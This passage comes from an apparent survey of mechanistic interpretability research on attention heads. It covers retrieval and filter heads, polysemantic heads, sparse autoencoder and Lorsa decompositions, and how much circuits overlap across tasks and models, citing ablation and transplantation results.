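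### Scoring heads by what they write

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) proposed logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), which includes a head's output in its score. It is meant for questions whose answers the model must infer from the text. For example, a document might say that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in Paris. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". The older score would not count this because the attended token and the written token differ. Under that older score, the top head scored only 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary needle test.

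LOCOS applies direct logit attribution to each source position j, for the correct answer token y:

φ_j = u_yᵀ (A_ij W_OV x_j).

Here u_y is the token's unembedding vector. A head therefore scores highly only if it attends to a position and writes towards the answer. In the researchers' example, a head that gives a position 30% of its attention but writes in an unrelated direction contributes about 0, while a head that gives the position 8% and writes towards the answer contributes 1.3.

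The score adds up these contributions over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text:

S = (sum of φ_j inside the needle) − n/(N − n) × (sum of φ_j outside it).

Here n is the length of the needle and N is the length of the whole text. In another example, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7 and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. Subtracting 58.3 × 12/2,988 ≈ 0.23 from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.47. The subtraction removes the effect of heads that would raise the answer's logit whichever tokens they attended to. Like other direct measures, the score doesn't detect heads that work by influencing later heads.

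Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ablated heads by replacing each head's queries with an average query, so that its attention no longer depended on which information was relevant to the current position. They measured performance by ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequences in the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

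| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Up to 50 random heads | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| Top 50 by the older retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle alone | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

The attention-only score compares the needle with other text in the same way but leaves out what the head writes. It did about as well as LOCOS in two of the other models and better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the 20 heads it ranked highest lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Including the head's output therefore makes the selection more reliable but doesn't improve it in every model.

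The ablation test risks being circular, since LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer and removing any such push should harm performance. The researchers checked this by ablating the lowest-scoring heads, which also affect the answer's logit strongly but do so from text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal.

The control tasks, which needed no retrieval from a document, were matching cities to countries, answering popular trivia questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy stayed near its normal level without the top LOCOS heads, so the model could still recall facts and calculate. A sum such as 47 + 23 requires the model to move the numbers from the question to the answer, so the model can evidently move some information without these heads.

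The same heads, selected on NoLiMa, were also important in other retrieval tasks. In five of the six models, ablating them lowered scores on the ordinary needle test, though less than on NoLiMa. In Qwen3-8B, ablation reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects as people move them. But in the Gemma and OLMo models, the heads selected by the older score mattered more for MuSiQue, which is evidence against a single pool of heads that serves every retrieval task equally.

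LOCOS thus gives good evidence of shared importance that is specific to retrieval, and shows that the chosen heads write towards the answer on NoLiMa. Researchers would need to measure what the same heads write in the other tasks to establish a shared operation. High attention isn't enough to infer one. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the heads of four vision-language models separately by where they look and by what they write. The two top-100 lists share only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model. Head 21.10 ranks first by attention in all four models but between 33rd and 55th by output.

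### The same task with examples or instructions

A prompt can present the same task through examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", or through an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is". *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the heads that each form activates on 17 simple tasks.

They use "retrieval head" differently from Wu and colleagues. They count a head as a retrieval head if multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix puts the correct answer among the top ten tokens on at least 10% of the prompts in a given form. "Tokyo" doesn't appear in either prompt above, so these heads retrieve facts that the model learned in training instead of copying from the text.

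Yang and colleagues also identified lexical task heads, whose outputs describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 writes "cities" in both forms of the capitals task. On average, the two forms of a task share 73% of its lexical task heads. The researchers conclude that the forms share retrieval heads too, but the 73% figure covers only lexical task heads.

To test whether the lexical task heads do the same thing in both forms, the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from the two forms had similar effects and recovered between 10% and 90% of the task's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work. When the researchers amplified the signal for the correct task in prompts the model had answered wrongly, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and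 their contributions to its logit increased.

This is evidence of a shared operation and, for the retrieval heads, of shared control. But it concerns two phrasings of one task, which is an easier case than two different tasks. Shared heads can produce different outputs in different tasks. For example, head 16.25 promotes "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. It might still perform the same general operation in both tasks, indicating what kind of answer the prompt needs.

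### Filter heads: moving a query to another list

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied a task closer to the shopping-list and colour tasks studied in GPT-2. The prompt gives a list and then asks for the item that meets a criterion, such as being a fruit. In Llama-70B, some heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the matching item. The researchers call them filter heads, after the programming function that keeps only items meeting a condition.

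To test what directs the heads' attention, the researchers ran the model on a source prompt that asked for a fruit and saved the heads' queries at the end of the prompt. Then they ran it on a different list with a request for a vehicle and replaced the heads' queries with the saved ones. If the saved queries encode the criterion "fruit", the heads should attend to the fruit in the new list, and the model should name it.

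Head 35.19 shifted its attention in this way, but replacing one head's query often had little effect on the answer because other heads counteracted the change. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to find a small set of heads that together changed the answer. For the task of selecting one object from a list, the set contained 79 of the 5,120 heads. When these heads' queries were replaced, the model ranked the intended item above all others in the list in 86.3% of cases, a percentage called the causality score.

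The saved query seems to contain the criterion rather than a particular answer, since the score was still 80% when the source list contained no matching item. When the researchers added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle", the heads selected an item that met either criterion in 65% of cases. The researchers also inserted the fruit query while swapping the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases, which shows that the heads find the target by matching the query to information in the keys.

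The heads found with object categories also worked, to varying degrees, for other criteria that depend on meaning. The score was 83.6% for people's professions, 57.6% for the country of a landmark and 50.4% for people's nationalities. It was only 4.1% for words that rhyme. Queries also transferred well between languages and between list formats.

The heads transferred less completely between tasks. The researchers used tasks that involved selecting one matching item, choosing from multiple-choice answers, finding the first or last match, counting, and checking whether any match was present. The heads found with the selection tasks overlapped heavily and mostly worked on one another's prompts, with scores of at least 70%. They failed on counting, although the heads found with counting worked to some extent on selection. Even the heads found with the task of checking for a match had little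 effect on that task.

Ablation gave similar results. The researchers prevented the filter heads for each task from moving information to the last token from anywhere except the start of the text. They used only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy without ablation was 100%.

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
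| Select one item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one, multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether a match is present | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Tasks can share heads even when their control signals aren't interchangeable. For example, the heads from tasks that ask for the first or last match also worked in the other selection tasks, but the queries saved from those first- and last-match tasks transferred poorly. A query for "the first fruit" may combine "first" with "fruit", so inserting it into another task also carries over an unwanted part of the original.

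Placing the question before the list brought the score close to zero. The model has then already processed the criterion when it reads each item, so it can record at the item's position whether the item matches. Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the items' internal representations with ones from other prompts, chosen so that only one item carried a record of matching. The model tended to choose that item even though it met neither the original criterion nor the one the researchers inserted at the end of the prompt. When the question came last, that record had little influence. The model can therefore use different mechanisms for the same request depending only on whether the question comes before or after the list.

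Filter heads match items to a criterion in several tasks, which is evidence of a shared operation. There is also partial evidence of shared control, because a query from one prompt often steers the heads in another. Concept induction heads, which copy word meanings, had a causality score of only 8% on the same test. Sharma and colleagues did not trace which earlier heads write the criterion into the query. Their experiments also reveal more about how filter heads select an item than about what the heads write once they attend to it.

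### A shared operation or general harm?

When an ablation lowers performance on many tasks, the removed heads may have done the same job in all of them, or the model may simply work less well. Random heads are a useful comparison but not always a fair one, because retrieval heads can be concentrated in layers where any removal is especially harmful. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) sets out a stricter measure,

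E = r̄ − t,

where t is the task score without the chosen heads and r̄ is the average score after removing other heads, with the same number from each layer. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.75, the chosen heads account for an extra loss of 0.45. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses a similar control in tasks where a model works through a long text item by item. Removing the heads ranked highest for finding the next item did more damage than removing the same number from the same layers.

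A layer-matched control still can't show that the chosen heads are specific to retrieval, since they may be more useful than their neighbours for everything. The recall and arithmetic tests in LOCOS address this by ruling out a general collapse of the model, but their questions are short. A stricter control would put the same questions after thousands of tokens of irrelevant text, to test whether the ablated model can still handle long inputs when it doesn't need to retrieve anything from them.

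Losing a single operation can also cause broad damage if many tasks depend on it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives examples of models that lose track of names, ignore formatting instructions or contradict their own earlier reasoning after their retrieval heads are ablated. All of these failures involve information from earlier in the text, though they look like a general loss of coherence. A model that couldn't retrieve that information reliably would make such errors even if the rest of it worked normally.

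In addition to ablating retrieval heads, Anand and colleagues restored the heads' outputs from an undamaged run. This recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the answer's lost probability, whereas restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not. Restoring heads that an ablation has removed is bound to undo some of its effect, so this result shows that information about the answer passes through these heads, but not that they process it the same way in every task.

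Query transplantation avoids the problem. If inserting queries from one prompt makes a model pick the one item in a new list that meets that prompt's criterion, general damage to the model can't explain the result. The same method could test retrieval heads on company filings. Researchers could save the queries from a question about revenue in one company's filing and insert them while the model answers a question about the number of employees in another's. If the model then gave the second company's revenue, the heads would be performing the same search in both filings.

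Most of this evidence concerns groups of heads. Gema and colleagues compared the top ten LOCOS heads with the ten heads that had the largest effects when patched individually, and found only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as mattering as a set. For filter heads too, replacing one query was often not enough to change the answer. A common pool of heads can serve several tasks collectively even if few of the heads matter much individually.

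## Heads that do several unrelated things

Removing the retrieval heads of a large model harms many tasks. Those heads may do the same job in each task, or some of them could be polysemantic heads, which have several unrelated roles and might do a different job in each. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes separating the functions within one head as an open research problem.

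To find such heads, researchers have examined what heads write across ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

### Splitting attention outputs into features

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable property, such as "this sentence is a question". The researchers laid the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, which gives a vector z of 768 numbers, and trained one autoencoder per layer to approximate it:

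z = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + error.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how strongly it is active (zero for most features at any position), and b is a constant. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a position, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with its reconstruction, the model kept 76% to 99% of the predictive benefit of that output. They judged about 80% of the features in a random sample to be interpretable.

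Each direction d_i consists of 12 slices, one for each head. The researchers used the lengths of the slices to estimate head k's share of feature i:

h_ik = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_j ‖d_ij‖.

A head's share of a feature is 1 if only that head writes it, and about 0.08 if the feature is spread evenly over the layer.

The features also suggested what the position signal in the name task encodes, which Wang and colleagues had not determined exactly. The important layer 5 features indicate whether the first mention of the repeated name came before or after "and", as in "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoders. At the second mention, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from sentences that had different names, an added opening and extra words between the two mentions, but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference,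 on a scale where zeroing those outputs gives 0%. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it kept about 43%. A signal tied to "and" is less general than a pointer to any place in a list, since normally only the last item in a list of eight follows "and".

### The roles of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads

For every head in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features in which that head had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, four had features of exactly two kinds, and the other 118 were more mixed. The estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic includes every head except the first 14. Also excluding the eight heads with one or two exceptions lowers it to 85%.

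The researchers tested one head, 10.2, without relying on features. They used one set of texts that repeat a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and another in which the model has to continue a web address after "pic.twitter.com/". Ablating 10.2 raised the loss on both sets more than ablating any other head in layer 10. Wang and colleagues had classed 10.2 as a backup name mover, which fits the digit copying, but continuing an address seems to require producing plausible characters rather than copying earlier ones. The ablation shows only that the head matters for both kinds of text, so the claim that it does something different in each depends on the features.

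Some of the heads from the name and acronym tasks look much the same in ordinary text, and others look quite different.

| Head | Role in the name and acronym tasks | Main features in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Previous-token, in all ten features |
| 9.9 | Name mover and letter mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover and letter mover | Completing capital letters, with some tracking of context |
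| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as what is happening to time |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up", "full" and "hard" |

Heads 9.0 and 10.1 copy names when the main name movers are missing, yet their leading features are unrelated to names, so the name task alone gives a poor idea of what they usually do. However, the autoencoders reconstruct the later layers badly on the name sentences. Kissane and colleagues suggest that these layers contain rare features for particular names, which an autoencoder has trouble learning. The absence of name features may therefore be partly due to the method.

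The main limitation is that the researchers inspected only ten features per head. The autoencoder for layer 5 has more than 44,000 features, and they inspected at most 120 of them, less than 0.3%. A head may have a second role whose features rank below its top ten, so they treat the 90% as a lower bound. The ranking is also only a rough guide to which features matter most to a head, and it misses features that several heads write together. But the estimate could also be too high, because the researchers judged by eye whether features were related, and they concede that they may have missed a pattern connecting features they considered unrelated.

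### A head for line widths, years and split words

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head across a large body of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps the model track line width, which it needs to decide where to break a line. The head attends from a newline to the previous one and uses the output of character-counting heads in the layer below.

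In ordinary text, the head attends in two other situations. The tokeniser splits years between 1000 and 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

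Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so what looks like three behaviours might be only one. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs on which it writes most strongly, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers treat this method as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because vectors can differ greatly in directions that don't affect the attention score.

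QK attributions show which features produce a given attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the method. It writes the residual stream at the reading position as a sum of features u_a with strengths α_a, and the stream at the source position as a sum of features w_b with strengths β_b, each with some error left over. The attention score, before scaling, is then

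x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b (u_aᵀ W_QK w_b) + error terms.

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. If the two features have strengths 3 and 2 and the weights give the pair a value of 1.5, the pair adds 9 to the score. Researchers rank the pairs by the size of their contributions to see what the head was matching. OV attributions do the same for the head's output, pairing a feature at the attended token with a feature that the head writes.

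For the years, the leading pair is "current token is 1" at the source and "current token is 776", or another three-digit ending, at the reading position. When Luger and colleagues tried successive years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although this pair suggests that it responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. An attribution explains one score in one text and doesn't give a rule for new inputs. It also doesn't explain by itself why the head ignored the other positions, which compete for attention in the softmax.

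Luger and colleagues chose this head because its behaviours separate cleanly, so it doesn't indicate how common such heads are. They found a middle-layer head harder to describe. They gave it 185 sentences listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. But the head is also active on some ordinary text that isn't about places. The researchers think they have found only part of what it does.

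### One operation spread over several heads

Under the attention superposition hypothesis, a model with more operations than heads spreads an operation over several heads, and each head carries parts of several operations. The name comes from superposition in the residual stream, where a model stores more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who studies one head sees fragments of different mechanisms, and removing the head slightly damages all of them.

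A polysemantic head doesn't have to involve superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head writes in many dimensions, so it can put unrelated results in different directions, and later components can distinguish them without using the output of other heads. An MLP neuron writes along a single line, so other neurons are needed to show which meaning of a polysemantic neuron applies. The researchers don't know whether the line-width head involves superposition.

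In research notes from January 2024, Anthropic showed that superposition between heads is possible in a toy model. The researchers generated five artificial operations, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights. They trained a model to reproduce the combined output of all five with only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the five attention patterns and OV weights. In the trained model, the five operations formed a regular geometric pattern, much like the one features form in toy models of superposition. Superposition mostly disappeared when the OV weights were dense (few of them were zero). The model received its attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys, so the experiment doesn't show that real heads can mix operations as freely.

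In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. The substitute has 100,000 features, and each moves between positions according to its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

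Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition. Some of the gap may arise because a feature that can combine many attention patterns is more flexible than one restricted to a single pattern, and so should fit better even without superposition. The researchers also found that an autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, so one operation may extend over several layers as well as several heads.

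### Replacing a layer's heads with thousands of smaller ones

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the underlying operations directly. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a replacement layer to predict the original layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, each replacement layer has about 6,000 heads instead of 12. Each head reads one direction at the attended position and writes along one direction, so its OV circuit has rank one. At each position, the layer uses only the 64 heads with the largest outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, each replacement layer has about 32,000 heads instead of 32 and uses 128 at each position.

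The heads are less independent than one would expect from these numbers, because they share QK circuits. Restricting the QK circuits to fewer dimensions made the replacement much less accurate, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and had each group of 64 heads share one. This leaves 96 separate QK circuits per layer in Pythia-160M.

Path patching on the replacement heads revealed versions of several known types: induction heads, name movers, successor heads and copy suppression heads. Most have narrower roles than the originals. One induction head in Pythia-160M handles last names, another handles abbreviations, and a third works only in Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, six heads carry the numbers in "36 + 62 =" to the last position. Three of them together identify the first number as 36, because one responds to values from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers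 ending in 6, 7 or 8.

In Pythia-160M, the replacement leaves about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Autoencoders generally leave less, but their task is easier because they reconstruct their own input. Most of the Lorsa heads are also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that starting training from directions the original heads use sharply reduces the number of inactive heads and improves reconstruction.

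He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head by counting how many it takes to account for 90% of its output. They report in an appendix that about half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. But in the main text they say that only about 25% of Lorsa heads come from several original heads, and they don't explain the difference.

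Either figure could overstate superposition. For example, one Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" comes about equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. Heads that do the same recognisable job are redundant, and a researcher could still understand either one alone. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head but become clear across several. In May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

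*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives another reason to doubt that heads are the right unit. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one parts, ignoring the boundaries between heads. Training favours parts that the model rarely needs, so it can do without most of them on any one input. To ensure this, the method removes the unneeded parts in whichever combinations do the most damage. The resulting attention parts have recognisable roles and typically span several heads. The model is very small, so larger models may distribute computation across heads differently.

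Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that heads become more polysemantic as models grow, but Elhelo and Geva found that smaller models combine more operations in one head.

### One operation or many kinds of content?

The number of roles a head has depends on how researchers describe them. Kissane and colleagues studied head 1.6, an induction head in a two-layer model, and found 586 features that it was mainly responsible for. One of them predicts "board" when a word that preceded "board" earlier in the text appears again. Of the 586 features, 450 passed a test for this kind of behaviour with their own tokens, compared with 3 of 500 features from a control group. The head's hundreds of content-specific roles can therefore also be described as a single operation, continuing a repeated sequence.

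Autoencoders and Lorsa encourage researchers to describe heads by content because each unit writes along a single direction. A head that copies any name needs many directions, so these methods divide it into many units even if it performs one operation. Luger and colleagues make this criticism and suggest that copying might be better understood as a single behaviour. The same objection applies to the 90% estimate. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small track the topic of the text and promote words that fit it. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but they note that it could equally be a general context head.

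The best-studied candidate for a head that performs a general operation in a large model is the answer selection head of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues found that heads involved in multiple-choice questions match a query for the answer with a "correct answer" feature on one of the options. They labelled heads by their role in the prompt they were studying, but expected them to have other roles too. When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads across ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest activity was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model labelled the sentiment of a text and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers.

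In each example analysed, the OV circuit copied whatever the model had stored at the attended token. The QK circuit used different features each time, but it always matched content the model had marked as relevant with a query for that kind of content. Principal component analysis, which had separated the line-width head's behaviours, found no clusters here.

Luger and colleagues then examined the weights by passing the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and searching for other features that end up close to it. Most of the nearest ones also mark relevant content, but not specifically in multiple-choice questions. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. The same test on the line-width head gave the opposite result: the nearest neighbours of a year feature were all about years. Their best guess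 is that the answer selection head performs one operation. They are not fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and can't yet state the operation precisely enough to check it against every text.

Other evidence for general operations is more limited. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is a candidate because it suppresses almost any word it attends to. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, for some heads, strengthening attention between chosen words improved performance on several translation tasks, and interprets this as a sign that the heads' outputs share some component. Cao and colleagues split the weights of name mover 9.6 into components and found none specific to "Mary". This fits a head that copies names in general, but they list it as a limitation of their decomposition, which may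 have missed such a component.

Describing a head by the content it handles can also hide differences in what it does with that content. *Head Pursuit* (2025) found that heads often specialise in producing words from a narrow area of meaning. A head that specialised in colours would appear to have one role, even if it copied colour words in some texts and suppressed them in others. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues more generally that sorting heads into named types makes it hard to see how the types are related.

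### Telling one operation from several

A researcher could test the two explanations by combining parts of the head's work that don't occur together in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues observed that the answer selection head's multiple-choice query never appears with its key for sentiment. A researcher could save the query from the end of a multiple-choice question and insert it while the model labels the sentiment of a review. If the head performs one general operation, it should attend to the content marked as relevant to the sentiment. If it contains separate mechanisms, the inserted query should match nothing. The line-width head is a useful comparison because its query for "776" should not make it attend to a newline.

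Sharma and colleagues' experiments on filter heads come closest to this test. Transplanted queries often worked across lists and across several selection tasks, but not in counting, so the heads' matching is general only within limits. For the answer selection head, Luger and colleagues compared features through the weights but report no such transplant. The test also covers only where a head reads. To test what it writes, researchers would have to measure the copy score separately for each kind of content.

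In May 2026, Luger and colleagues said they would like to see a more direct test of polysemanticity. It would split a head into several new heads that each isolate one behaviour, then check that together they reproduce the original output. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier trained a wide layer of simpler heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy, and the researchers turned to narrower experiments after failing to solve the training problems.

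A successful split would not by itself show that the original head had several operations, because a general copying head could also be divided by content, with one new head for names and another for colours. The new heads would need to be tested on content that wasn't used to fit them. If a head fitted only on names also reproduced the original's behaviour on colours, the two roles would be one operation. If it failed on colours while a second new head handled them, the roles would be separate, at least in that model. Lorsa can't settle this in its present form, because a head that writes along a single direction has little capacity to copy a second kind of word.

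## Overlap across many tasks and models, and how to measure it

Examining a single head takes a lot of work, so researchers have also looked for reuse by finding circuits for many tasks automatically and counting what they share. Early results were consistent with the 78% overlap between the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2024) found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) found that string-editing operations with similar functions have overlapping circuits.

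These comparisons are between similar tasks. The overlap between those tasks is evidence of a shared mechanism only if dissimilar tasks overlap much less.

### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task (IOI), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B.

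Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is too slow for thousands of prompts. Li and Subramani therefore estimated the effect of patching component c as

score ≈ (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c.

Here x is the prompt, x′ is an altered prompt with a different answer, a_c is the component's output, and L is the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a_c measures how fast L changes as the output changes, so the product approximates the effect of swapping one output for the other. The estimate is unreliable where the gradient happens to be close to zero. Their first method, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. Their second, RelP, uses the same kind of product but changes the rules for calculating the gradient.

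For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the top-scoring 10% of components formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over all the task's prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 60 of them belong to the task's circuit, that share is 86%.

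A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other circuits does. For task A, the specificity gap is

gap = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit).

Li and Subramani measured both properties for circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, and for circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLPs.

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
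|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits consist of whole components, removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they vary so much from prompt to prompt that they barely describe the task as a whole. These results come from setting outputs to zero, but replacing each output with its average instead changed the gaps for whole components only slightly, to 1.6 and 6.9 points.

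A small gap can mean that every task needs the same components, or that the chosen components matter no more than others. To distinguish these, Li and Subramani also removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. Removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP circuits, the extra loss was only 11%, so removing almost any set of that size would have done much of the damage. The RelP average also combines models with different results. The gap is about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

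For the next test, they kept only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit, then divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. Removing the shared part did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing an exclusive part generally harmed the other task about as much as its own. But removing addition's exclusive part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

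A circuit depends more on the method used to find it than on the task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. The low index of 0.17 for names and acronyms in GPT-2 Small could therefore partly reflect the difference in methods.

### How much of the overlap comes from heads?

Most of this evidence concerns MLPs, which don't move information between positions. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, and a prompt's circuit contains 24 components. MLPs make up 93.5% of the task circuits that EAP-IG finds in the base model and 98.5% of those it finds in the instruction-tuned one. Two circuits that each contained 24 of the 26 MLPs would share at least 22, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 however different the tasks were. Removing nearly all of a model's MLPs should also harm every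 task. A random set of components can't be properly matched to such a circuit for comparison, because only two MLPs remain outside it.

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLPs, and its circuits contain more heads than MLPs. We can estimate the overlap in heads alone from the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report. The name circuit has about 39 heads and 21 MLPs, and it shares an average of 28 components with each of the other five circuits. Given the circuits' sizes, at most about 18 of these can be MLPs on average, so at least nine must be heads, compared with 2.2 expected by chance. This overlap of at least four times chance is similar to the four to eight times that Merullo and colleagues' data give for dissimilar tasks in GPT-2 Medium.

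All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components (14 MLPs and three heads). Li and Subramani examined where these heads attend from the last position, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the start marker | Attention to the body of the prompt | Main targets in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% | None reported |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% | Answer labels in multiple-choice questions |
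| 15.18 | 14% | 74% | Digits, truth values and names |

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Head 15.18 is the most likely of the three to be a general mover head. It gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the truth values in logic problems. But the 47% in IOI covers all the names in the sentence, so the head may not attend more to the right name than to the others. Li and Subramani also did not measure what the head writes. They say the evidence that these components are general-purpose is preliminary.

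The large gaps for neuron circuits don't apply to heads, because those circuits contain only MLP neurons. To test whether heads alone can form specific circuits, researchers would need to remove heads while leaving every MLP in place, then compare the effect with that of removing random heads.

Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable interpretation of their results. Low specificity counts against a circuit only if different tasks ought to have different circuits. Training may instead produce reusable operations, which could help models generalise. Their example is learning from examples in a prompt, which probably works because a model can apply the same retrieval operations to new content. If so, the shared components are worth studying in their own right, and a good mover head ought to appear in many circuits. But the same overlap would arise if the components simply kept the model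 working, so counting shared components isn't enough to show which interpretation is right.

### Heads that look like name movers in three models

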